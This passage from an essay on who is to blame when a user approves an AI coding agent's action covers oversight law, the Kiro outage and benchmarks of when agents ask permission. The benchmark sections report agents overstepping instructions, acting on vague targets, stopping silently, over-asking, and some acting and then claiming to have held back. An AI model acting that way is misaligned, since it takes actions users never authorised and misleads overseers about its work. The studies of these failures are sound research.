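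Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) names the worry that a person will be blamed for the failure of an automated system they had little control over. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. A moral crumple zone protects the system and its makers, because the nearest human takes the blame.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where much of the blame fell on the operators. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the plant had sent the valve a signal to close. The operators took the light to mean that the valve had closed. Someone who approves a raw delete command is in a similar position, because the prompt shows the command but not what will be lost.

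Ben Green makes a related argument about governments in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms and found that they rely on oversight that the evidence suggests people can't provide. The requirement then makes a faulty algorithm look acceptable, because a person is supposedly there to catch its mistakes. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the oversight works before they use the algorithm.

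The overseers Green discusses are officials deciding about other people, whereas someone using a coding agent is often deciding about their own files. But his remedy also suits coding agents. A developer who cites the permission prompt as a safeguard should be able to show that users stop dangerous actions when they see the prompt.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) extend this criticism to agents. They argue that developers, organisations and users should share the work of oversight, which now falls almost entirely on users. A good approver has to judge each step as an expert in the task would, anticipate side effects, follow a plan over many steps and remember what the agent has already done, while also trying to finish their own work.

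One proposal is that whoever oversees an agent should not benefit from having its output approved. This rule makes sense in a bank, but hardly any individual user could meet it. A user who asks an agent to delete branches, for example, wants the job done, so they have a reason to say yes before the confirmation prompt appears.

Mitchell and colleagues also claim that overseeing agents erodes the skills needed to oversee them. Theirs is a position paper, and much of its evidence comes from other kinds of automation or from early studies of chatbots, so the claim is plausible but unproven for permission prompts. The argument about blame doesn't depend on this claim, because approving actions is demanding even for someone whose skills are intact.

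One objection is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is expected to authorise. A bad command takes effect as soon as the user approves it, whereas a bad search result has no effect until somebody relies on it.

### The work of supervising

Answering prompts is only part of the work users take on. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities and used a language model to find those in which an agent handled a task in a way its user didn't expect. The 4,367 posts they found described 6,623 incidents. In 276 incidents the agent took a consequential step without asking, and in 81 it asked when it should have gone ahead.

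People post about what surprises or annoys them, so these counts don't measure how common each failure is. In a follow-up, 73 experienced users each judged five of the study's 23 kinds of failure. The number who had experienced each kind was unrelated to how often Reddit users reported it.

The participants rated the seriousness of needless asking at 1.93 out of 5 on average, among the lowest scores. They tended to expect the most serious failures to be the hardest to notice, and they rated taking a consequential step without asking as both serious and hard to notice. This weakens the case for blaming users, who can't be at fault for missing something they had no realistic way to see. But only 14 to 17 people rated each failure, many of them without having experienced it, and some may have assumed that a hidden failure must be serious.

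One participant described an agent that had changed more than it was asked to. The participant looked through all the changes, threw them away and redid the fix by hand. They now check every change before committing it because they no longer trust the agent's summaries. They rated the failure only slightly serious and would probably delegate to an agent again. As Mittal and colleagues point out, the rating doesn't reflect the work the participant describes. The study didn't measure the hours users spend on such work, so we can't compare that time with the time agents save.

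In another 763 incidents, an agent departed from the expected course, for example by getting a plan approved and then doing something else. The approval doesn't make the user responsible in that case, because the user approved a different action.

### Why the decision may still belong to the user

If approval prompts expose users to unfair blame, one solution is to remove them, but that takes away decisions only users are entitled to make, because the files, money and relationships are theirs. An automatic reviewer may be better at detecting a destructive command, but it can't determine whether someone still cares about an abandoned draft or would rather lose $50 than send a friend a curt email.

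In medicine, a patient's consent has long given the surgeon authority to operate while leaving the surgeon responsible for doing it competently. The surgeon understands the operation far better than the patient but still needs consent, because it is the patient's body. A patient who signs the form has not agreed to take the blame if the surgeon leaves a sponge inside.

Permission prompts could work the same way. The user would decide whether the old branches should be deleted, and the developer would be responsible for the agent finding the right branches and describing them accurately. This would give most of what they want to both Elish, whose complaint is about blame, and those who defend the user's authority to decide.

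The argument doesn't free the user of all responsibility. A patient who hides an allergy shares the blame for the reaction, and a user who knows that Dana keeps unfinished work on the server shouldn't approve the deletion without mentioning it. It also doesn't support asking about everything, because a standing rule gives the user a say too.

### What the developer still answers for

The developer can't know whose work is on the server, but it knows things that no single user can, such as how often people approve dangerous commands and how much worse they get at catching them after fifty prompts. Anthropic has published figures on both. A company that has such figures and still relies on a confirmation prompt to stop a disaster can foresee that the prompt will often fail.

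The developer also has control, because it chooses which actions need a prompt, what the prompt displays and which button is easiest to press. If the button beside "Yes" allows all future pushes, and a later push destroys a colleague's work, the developer is partly to blame for making such a broad permission available in one click.

The default matters most for people who never change it. Under automatic review, these users may never see the deletion. If the reviewer approves it, they have at most chosen to use the product, while the developer supplied both the agent that proposed the deletion and the model that approved it. Making automatic review the default therefore moves some responsibility back towards the developer. Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes by hand moves a little back to users who have read the advice.

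Mitchell and colleagues also warn that if a developer uses approvals as evidence that the agent did well, and trains on them, careless approvals from tired users could teach the agent to write prompts that are easy to approve. They present this feedback loop as a possibility and don't show that it has happened. A developer could guard against it by checking approvals against an independent measure of whether the action was right.

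The user often works for an employer, who decides whether staff may use automatic review, how much output to expect, and whether a second person has to approve changes to shared systems. A manager who requires staff to approve actions by hand, but sets a schedule that leaves no time to read what they approve, has much the same responsibility as a developer whose agent sends too many prompts.

### The European rules on oversight

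Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Their providers must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies
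- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- interrupt the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must give the job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. An employer who hands the approvals to an overworked junior employee may therefore be in breach even if nothing goes wrong.

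These duties don't apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. They wouldn't normally cover an agent that tidies a code repository.

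Mitchell and colleagues object that governance frameworks list what overseers must be able to do but hardly address whether people can realistically do it for every decision. Knowing about automation bias doesn't eliminate it. Even so, Article 14 puts the first duty on the provider. If a hiring agent's prompts are unreadable, the provider can't meet its design duty by pointing out that someone clicked yes. Article 14 does not settle who compensates an applicant whom the agent wrongly rejected.

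### Undoing a purchase in the United States

American law on electronic transactions gives an approval step a more direct effect. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law from 1999. Section 10, which the Arizona State Legislature enacted as *44-7010. Effect of change or error*, lets an individual undo an electronic transaction if they made an error while dealing with "the electronic agent of another person" and that agent gave them no opportunity to prevent or correct it. On learning of the error, the individual must also promptly notify the other side, take reasonable steps to return what they received, and not have used or benefited from it.

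The drafters had in mind someone who orders 1,000 items from an automated shop when they meant to order 100. Their official comment cites a confirmation screen as one way to give the buyer an opportunity to correct the error. If the shop shows one, the buyer loses this right to undo the purchase and has to rely on other law. A confirmation step therefore helps buyers catch mistakes if they read it, but it also protects the seller when they don't.

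Lawyers disagree about whether the rule also covers mistakes by a user's own AI agent. Stern and Greenwood (2025), in *From Fine Print to Machine Code*, imagine a shopping agent that buys 100 self-heating mugs instead of one. They argue that the customer may reverse such a purchase if the agent provided no means to prevent or correct the error, and that the agent's provider can't remove this right by contract. A customer who had a chance to review the order and let it stand has arguably ratified it, or adopted it as their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* also reads the rule broadly, adding that it applies "even if the user made the error".

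The rule's wording favours a narrower reading. It covers only the individual's own errors, and the official comment leaves an electronic agent's errors to other rules, including the general law of mistake. The user's own shopping agent is also hard to describe as the agent of "another person", although one could argue it belongs to the company that runs it. Stern and Greenwood themselves call this area of law largely untested.

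| What happens | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|
| The buyer types 100 instead of 1 into a shop's ordering bot, which shows no confirmation | The buyer can undo the order | The same |
| The buyer makes the same slip, but the bot shows the order for confirmation first | Section 10 gives no right to undo it | The same |
| The buyer's own agent orders 100 instead of 1 without showing the order | The general law of mistake applies | The buyer can undo the order |
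| The buyer's own agent shows an order for 100, and the buyer approves it | The general law of mistake applies | The buyer has arguably ratified the order |

The general law of mistake is harder to use. A buyer usually has to show that the mistake was basic to the deal and did them real harm, that they did not bear the risk of it, and either that the seller had reason to know of it or that enforcing the deal would be grossly unfair. In Stern and Greenwood's example, an agent books a hotel in Paris, France, for a conference in Paris, Texas. If the agent had mentioned the Texas conference in a note to the hotel, the hotel might have had reason to know of the mistake.

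A user may be unable to get money back from a bank even if they never approved the purchase. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) explains that under the federal rules for consumer bank accounts, a payment is presumed authorised once the customer has given an agent the credentials to pay, even if the agent exceeds what the customer intended. Asking before each purchase lets the customer stop a bad one, but failing to ask doesn't make the payment unauthorised.

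According to Tech Policy Press, European contract law instead binds the user to an agent's act only if the act falls within the authority they granted or the other party could reasonably rely on the appearance of authority. A record of exactly what the user approved could therefore determine whether they have to honour the deal.

None of these transaction rules would help Dana, because deleting a branch isn't a sale or a payment.

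### Terms of service

Proskauer, another US law firm, expects courts to look first to the terms of service when a user and a developer dispute an agent's mistake. The terms for early AI gadgets that could act for their owners generally disclaimed responsibility for what the product did and required users to cover claims arising from its use. The user would generally bear the risk unless a product's terms are more generous or consumer law overrides them.

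Courts sometimes refuse to enforce terms that a company has hidden or that are grossly unfair. If a court did so, Proskauer thinks it might start from the principle in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act that a machine's actions bind the person who uses it. But according to the Act's official comment, the intention behind such a contract comes from the "programming and use" of the machine. Different people program and use an AI agent, so if the developer built it to favour a partner's shop over better offers, the user would have a stronger argument that the resulting purchase wasn't really theirs.

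Proskauer also foresees that as users get used to an agent, they will approve transactions without vetting them. A contract can make users liable for those transactions whether or not they are to blame, which is another reason not to treat liability as a measure of fault.

### The Kiro outage

In December 2025, part of Amazon's cloud business, AWS, went down after engineers used Kiro, the company's own coding agent. The Financial Times reported this on 19 February 2026, and Amazon disputed the report the next day, according to TechTarget.

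GeekWire reports that four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that engineers had let Kiro make changes, and that it had decided to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption. A senior employee said that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue without human intervention and called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The Decoder, citing the newspaper, reports that the tool had its operator's permissions and that nobody else had to approve the change.

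Amazon replied that the cause was user error, "specifically misconfigured access controls", and that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The interruption affected one service, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region, and no customer contacted the company about it. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company added that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before taking any action, and that users configure what it may do.

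The newspaper's sources also described a second incident, involving another Amazon AI tool. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false", and later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in the company.

The competing accounts of the December outage can be reconciled, because the engineer's role may have been too broad and the agent may also have chosen a destructive fix within it. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment. But the role only made the deletion possible, and a script that doesn't choose its own steps would not have come up with it.

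Neither account makes clear whether Kiro asked anyone before the deletion. Either an engineer approved a drastic step, or someone had changed Kiro's default of asking first or allowed such actions in advance, in which case the default is little defence. Either way, "user error" describes the last human decision but doesn't explain why one person's mistake could take down a service. Amazon itself went further than correcting the user by making peer review mandatory for access to production systems.

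There is reason for caution about both accounts, since the newspaper's sources were anonymous and Amazon sells Kiro. A similar dispute followed in March over outages on Amazon's shopping site. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a trend of incidents, and according to CNBC the reference was deleted before a meeting about them. Amazon replied that only one of those incidents had involved AI tools, and that its systems had let a user error spread further than it should have.

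### Three prompts for one deletion

Back to Dana's lost work. Suppose the company lets any developer delete any branch, no backup exists, and the user approves the deletion of all twelve branches after one of these prompts:

- The vague prompt shows a delete command that takes the branch names from a hidden file. It is the second prompt of the day.
- The accurate prompt lists the branches, warns that three contain work found nowhere else, names Dana and Tom, and states that nobody can restore them. It is also the second of the day.
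- The late prompt has the same accurate text, but it is the fiftieth of the day, and most of the others were about harmless file edits that the developer's default settings didn't allow automatically.

This is how the responsibility might divide:

| | Vague | Accurate | Accurate, but the fiftieth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | The user allowed a deletion without knowing of what | The user allowed exactly this deletion, as far as company rules permit | The same as for the accurate prompt |
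| The user's blame | Some, for not opening the list | Most of it, for not asking Dana | Less, but still substantial |
| The developer's blame | Most of it, for hiding the names | Little, if the information was correct | More, for the 49 prompts before it |
| The company's blame | Some, for letting one person delete colleagues' work | Some, for the same reason | Some, and more if it set a pace that left no time to read |

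One party can deserve more blame without another deserving less. In the third case, the developer deserves more because it could foresee how fifty prompts would affect a reader. The user's attention was partly beyond their control, which reduces their blame, but they are still at fault because Dana's name was on the screen and they could have messaged her in a minute.

Legal liability may hardly differ between the three cases. The company presumably owns the code, so it bears the loss, and whether it can recover anything from the developer depends mainly on the contract between them. The wording of the prompt could matter in a lawsuit, but it matters far more to whether the user deserves a reprimand.

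Small changes in the facts can greatly change who is to blame. If the user had turned down a rule allowing routine edits, they would be partly responsible for the 49 earlier prompts. If the accurate prompt had instead wrongly listed payments-retry as already merged, the user could reasonably have relied on it, and the blame would shift back to the developer. If the agent had deleted a thirteenth branch, the user would not have approved that deletion.

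If a harness logs only the user's "yes", all these cases look alike afterwards. The harness should also record the prompt as the user saw it, how many prompts came before it, and who chose the settings.

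## Testing whether an agent asks at the right times

After Dana loses her work, a good log helps determine who was at fault. A developer who wants to prevent such losses has to find out beforehand how the agent behaves across many requests.

An agent under-asks when it acts but the user wanted to be asked, and over-asks when it asks but the user wanted it to act. A test that counts only one of these mistakes rewards an extreme, because an agent can avoid over-asking by never asking and under-asking by always asking.

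The test also has to record whether the agent asked for permission or for information, since an agent can stop at the right moment and ask the wrong question. A model may recommend asking first when a tester describes a deletion, but run the command without asking when it has the tools.

### Four possible answers

*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) tests for all of this with 156 short scenarios. Each contains an instruction, some context and one proposed tool call. The model can act, ask for permission, request a missing fact or refuse.

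Of these scenarios, 96 form 48 matched pairs. The two scenarios in a pair differ in only one feature, and there are 12 pairs for each of four features: whether the user requested the action, how serious a mistake would be, whether the action is reversible, and whether other people will see the result. In one pair, the user asks the agent to clean up generated files, and the proposed call either moves a thumbnail to the Trash or deletes it permanently. In another, the calendar edit is the same, but the user has asked the agent either to move a meeting or to look for conflicts and report them.

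Most of the remaining scenarios are checks. Some describe harmless actions in alarming words, such as "permanently delete" for a disposable cache file, and 12 leave out a fact the agent needs.

Ten models from five families judged every scenario five times. Three computer-science students also labelled all 156 scenarios, and at least two of them agreed on 149. The majority label was to act in 69 of these, ask for permission in 71, request a fact in 8 and refuse in 1.

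### Why one score misleads

An agent that always acts matches the annotators' judgments on 69 of the 149 scenarios (46.3 per cent), nearly the same as one that always asks for permission, which matches them on 71 (47.7 per cent).

| Policy or model | Agreement with annotators | Under-asking | Over-asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always act | 46.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Always ask for permission | 47.7% | 0% | 100% |
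| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.1% | 54.8% | 19.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 68.7% | 36.5% | 20.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 73.4% | 20.2% | 29.0% |

The annotators would not act in 80 of the scenarios, and under-asking here is the share of those 80 where the model acted. Over-asking is the share of the other 69 where the model held back, including a few where it refused.

Flash-Lite has the highest agreement of the ten models, but whether it is the best choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Across the 149 scenarios, it would make about 16 unwanted actions and 20 needless stops. Always asking would produce 69 needless stops and no unwanted actions, so it beats Flash-Lite if an unwanted action is more than about three times as bad as a needless stop. Losing a colleague's work is surely more than three times as bad. But this calculation assumes that the person answering stays attentive, which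 is unlikely if the agent asks about everything.

A system can score well without detecting what matters in a scenario. After seeing the scenarios, Pochampally wrote a simple keyword rule as a counterexample. It requests a fact if the text contains one of 15 phrases that suggest missing information, asks for permission if one of 14 risk words appears outside the instruction, and otherwise acts. The rule agreed with the annotators on 69.1 per cent of scenarios, a higher rate than eight of the ten models achieved. But its answer changed in only 9 of the 48 matched pairs, while the models shifted in the intended direction in 22 to 34 of them. Flash-Lite was among the less responsive models, and raising the stakes never changed how often it acted.

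A model can also react too strongly to a change. When the user hadn't requested the action, every model's rate of acting fell by 78 to 100 percentage points. The annotators' votes for acting fell only from 80.6 to 52.8 per cent, and a majority still favoured acting in eight of the 12 cases. The models treated an unrequested action as nearly forbidden, while the annotators thought it depended on the situation. Matched pairs show whether a model responds to a difference, but people still have to decide how much the difference should matter.

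Pairs are also hard to write. Pochampally found that 13 of the 24 pairs about stakes and reversibility also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. Removing the flawed pairs reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's measured response to higher stakes from 41.7 points to 12.0 and raised Claude Opus 4.8's from 65.0 to 100.

The wording of the test also matters. The share of decisions in which GPT-OSS-20B chose to act varied by up to 52.5 percentage points across five equivalent ways of presenting the same decisions, compared with 4.2 for Opus 4.8.

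### From judging to acting

Pochampally then gave the models 48 of the scenarios as tasks, with 15 simulated tools and up to three turns. The models no longer saw a proposed action and had to choose their own, but they could always ask the user a question. All ten asked for permission less often than they had when judging. These are five of them:

| Model | Asked when judging | Asked when acting |
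|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 47.5% | 4.2% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 40.0% | 6.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.5% | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.6% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.2% | 15.8% |

A developer who chose Flash-Lite for its high agreement would get an agent that asked in about one task in 24.

The experiment doesn't show what caused the drop, because three things changed at once. The proposed action was hidden, the reply format was different, and the instructions no longer mentioned permission. A model could also have avoided the need to ask by choosing a safer action, such as using the Trash. Two reviewers checked a sample of the tool calls and estimated that about 95 per cent did what the scenario had originally proposed, so this probably explains little of the drop.

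### What happens after the answer

When a model ended a task with a question, Pochampally replied "Yes, go ahead with that action" and let it continue. This produced 227 continuations from eight models. Before looking at the results, Pochampally sorted the questions by what they requested:

| What the model asked | Continuations in which it then acted |
|---|---|
| Simple permission | 97.5% (117 of 120) |
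| Permission mixed with a request for information | 75.0% |
| A choice between alternatives | 65.0% |
| When to act | 33.3% |

The simple questions worked as they should. The 75 per cent for mixed questions is more worrying than it looks, because a plain yes doesn't give the agent the information it asked for. If an agent asks "Which branches do you mean, and may I delete them?", hears "yes" and starts deleting, it may be guessing which ones the user meant, and a test that counted this as a successful approval would miss that.

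In a separate set of tests, Pochampally refused the request, and none of the models carried out the refused action in 268 valid attempts. The tasks were short and the tools were simple, so this is weak evidence about whether agents will find another way to do what the user refused, a behavior one interviewee described to Salerno and colleagues.

### When the rule is explicit

The same kinds of model do much better if somebody tells them when to ask. Pochampally gave three models written policies. One policy let the agent reschedule a meeting if every attendee was an employee, unless the meeting was in a protected time slot. Each model's score, the average of its accuracy on cases where it should act and its accuracy on cases where it should ask, was between 97.3 and 100 per cent. None attempted an unauthorised action. The models also chose correctly at all 17 decision points adapted from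 retail customer-service tasks, where the policy required the customer's confirmation before certain changes.

A team that wants the agent to ask before deleting a shared branch should therefore write that down rather than relying on the model to infer it. But these tests were brief, and an agent can lose an instruction in a long conversation, as Summer Yue's did. A longer version of the test should include a conversation long enough for that to happen.

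### How far the annotators agreed

The three students agreed only moderately. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.543 for whether to act at all and 0.437 for the choice among all four responses. Pochampally also compared each student with the other two on scenarios where those two agreed, and found that the student matched them 74 to 80 per cent of the time. Flash-Lite's 73.4 per cent is just below that range, so a much higher score might only mean that a model had learned these three students' habits.

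The scores also depend heavily on the annotator. Sonnet 5 agreed with one student on 52.7 per cent of scenarios and with another on 77.9 per cent, although the ranking of the models stayed similar.

The scenarios are synthetic, and each of the four features rests on only three basic situations. Too few of the majority labels are requests or refusals for the benchmark to rank models on those responses. It can show that a single score is unreliable, but a developer can't use it to estimate how often users of a real product would want to be asked.

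### Asking, refusing and quietly stopping

DelegationBench's scenarios are short, and its tools don't keep track of earlier changes. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (July 2026), Ji, Zhang and colleagues tested agents in working software environments on 69 operations tasks, such as deleting stale branches.

They kept the environment and the correct action the same and changed only the instruction. It varied in how clearly it said what to do, how precisely it identified the target, and whether it placed the action on a contained system or a shared one. The vaguest instructions referred to something like "the old one" when several objects fit the description. This gave 32 versions of each task and 2,208 prompts in all. The agents ran with permission prompts switched off, so only the model could decide to stop.

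| Harness and model | Asked | Refused | Stopped without either | Overstepped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 44.5% | 0.0% | 7.0% | 27.0% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3% | 2.2% | 10.4% | 27.9% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 31.8% | 0.2% | 18.6% | 32.6% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 10.5% | 2.5% | 25.7% | 32.2% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 1.7% | 0.0% | 4.2% | 46.3% |

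An agent overstepped if it changed the wrong thing or did more than the task required. In most of the remaining runs, the agent completed the task correctly. The abstract's figures for runs that crossed a boundary are much higher, at 55.8 to 67.8 per cent, but they are percentages of only the runs in which the agent acted.

A question and a quiet stop both leave the branches on the server, so a test that only compares the server before and after gives the same result for both. But the user can answer a question with one reply and let the agent finish, whereas after a quiet stop they have to find out why the branches are still there. Some quiet stops are more useful because they are dry runs, in which the agent lists what it would delete.

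Codex-5.1-mini asked three times as often in Codex as in OpenCode, an open harness that works with many models. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier by offering it as a tool, but they didn't test this. The extra questions did not reduce overstepping, which was about 32 per cent in both harnesses. The agent made fewer quiet stops in Codex, and also fewer correct completions, at 15.5 per cent compared with 25.3 per cent in OpenCode. Scoring ended with the agent's final message, so we can't tell how many of the questions would have led to a correct result if somebody had answered.

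The agents that Ji and colleagues tested asked more often when the target was vague, but danger hardly affected whether they acted. They acted in 65.5 per cent of runs on contained systems and 64.0 per cent on shared or production ones. In DelegationBench, by contrast, all ten models were less willing to act when they judged an irreversible action. The DelegationBench models also requested the missing fact in all 600 trials of the 12 scenarios written to lack one, whereas every configuration that Ji and colleagues tested still acted in at least 36 per cent of runs when the target was vaguest. When agents acted on these vaguest targets, they changed the wrong thing in three quarters of runs.

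This is only suggestive because the two studies used different models and tasks, but it fits Pochampally's finding that models asked less when they had tools. None of the three models Ji and colleagues used was among the leaders by late 2026, and newer models may guess less.

### Scoring both halves of a pair

A test can prevent agents that always proceed or always stop from scoring well by giving credit only when an agent handles both tasks in a pair correctly. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) contains 263 pairs of tasks in simulated environments. In one task of each pair, the agent has everything it needs and should finish. In the other, a single change, such as a missing detail, a failed tool or two contradictory records, makes it wrong to continue, and the agent has to refuse or ask for clarification.

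An agent that always acts fails the second half of every pair, and one that always refuses fails the first, so both score zero. An agent that acts at random with probability $p$ gets both halves right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25 per cent.

The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 59.5 per cent of pairs right. On average, the models succeeded on 80.6 per cent of tasks they should have done and 59.1 per cent of those they should have stopped. Even the paired score can hide which mistake a model makes. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 59.4 per cent, almost the same as Gemini, but their results on the two halves were very different:

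| Model | Acted correctly | Stopped correctly | Both halves correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |

In 17.8 per cent of the runs where the agent should have stopped, it held back but never told the user. Liu and colleagues count these as failures, though giving partial credit for them barely changed the ranking. In another 2.6 per cent, the agent took the action and then claimed to have held back. Several models also checked too late. For example, seven models cancelled a flight before noticing that the instructions for rebooking it contradicted each other. A test based only on the final message could score some of these runs as cautious.

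AgentAbstain counts refusing and asking a question equally as successes, so it can't show whether an agent asks for the right thing. Software generated the tasks, but three annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

### Whether agents that ask overstep less

*Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that agents that check with the user exceed their instructions less often, as we would expect if asking prevents mistakes. The finding comes from AuthorizationBench, a set of 286 tasks based on 44 real cases of agents going too far. Four models, each with two reasoning settings and three harnesses, produced 6,864 runs. In 19.2 per cent of them, the agent did something the user had not authorised.

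A simulated user replied only when the agent contacted it. It refused any proposal that went beyond the instructions and answered questions, but did not volunteer where the limits were. Agents overstepped in 14.0 per cent of runs in which they consulted this user before completing the task, compared with 21.6 per cent of the other runs. These figures and the overall rate imply that agents consulted the user in roughly a third of runs.

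This association doesn't show that asking caused the difference. A more careful model might both ask more and overstep less, and some tasks may make the limits so obvious that the agent both asks about them and respects them. Codex-5.1-mini's results are a reason for caution, since it asked far more often in one harness without overstepping less. A researcher could test for cause by running the same agent on the same tasks and requiring it to consult the user in a random half of the runs. The simulated user also never approved an overstep, so any benefit from asking could be smaller with a person who sometimes does.

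AuthorizationBench counts oversteps even if they do no damage, such as archiving unimportant emails when the user wanted only suggestions. Tests that check only for harm would miss these harmless oversteps, which were about as common in this study as harmful ones. But the benchmark measures only whether an agent asks too little, so an agent that asked about every step could score very well.

### A testing protocol

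A developer could combine the strengths of these tests as follows, whether to compare finished agents or to check one that has been trained to ask:

1. **Write matched pairs.** Keep the repository the same and change one thing, such as whether a backup exists or whether the user asked to delete the old branches or only list them. Include pairs in which only a fact is missing and pairs in which only permission is missing. Write many for each feature, because with 12 pairs a single change of answer moves the result by about eight points.
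2. **Report both error rates.** Give under-asking and over-asking separately, and count refusals and quiet stops apart from questions. Include always acting and always asking in the results for comparison.
3. **Let the agent use tools.** Test it in the harness that users will have, with its usual prompts and rules, and check what changed on the server as well as what the agent reported. Then repeat the test with the harness's prompts switched off, in a safe copy, to see how much of the caution comes from the model.
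4. **Continue after the question.** Reply with a yes, a no, a correction, an answer that omits the requested fact, and silence. Check whether the agent does exactly what the reply allowed. If it asked which branches to delete and heard only "yes", it should ask again.
5. **Run trials with real users.** Let people use the agent for their own work. Afterwards, show them a sample of the questions it asked and the actions it took without asking, and have them mark which they would have wanted to decide.

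None of the four studies included that last step. It would measure both mistakes against what the agent's user wanted, and a separate audit with planted requests could check how carefully the same users review requests before approving them. The results should show the spread between users as well as the average. If three students with similar training disagree about when to ask, a developer shouldn't expect one setting to suit every user.
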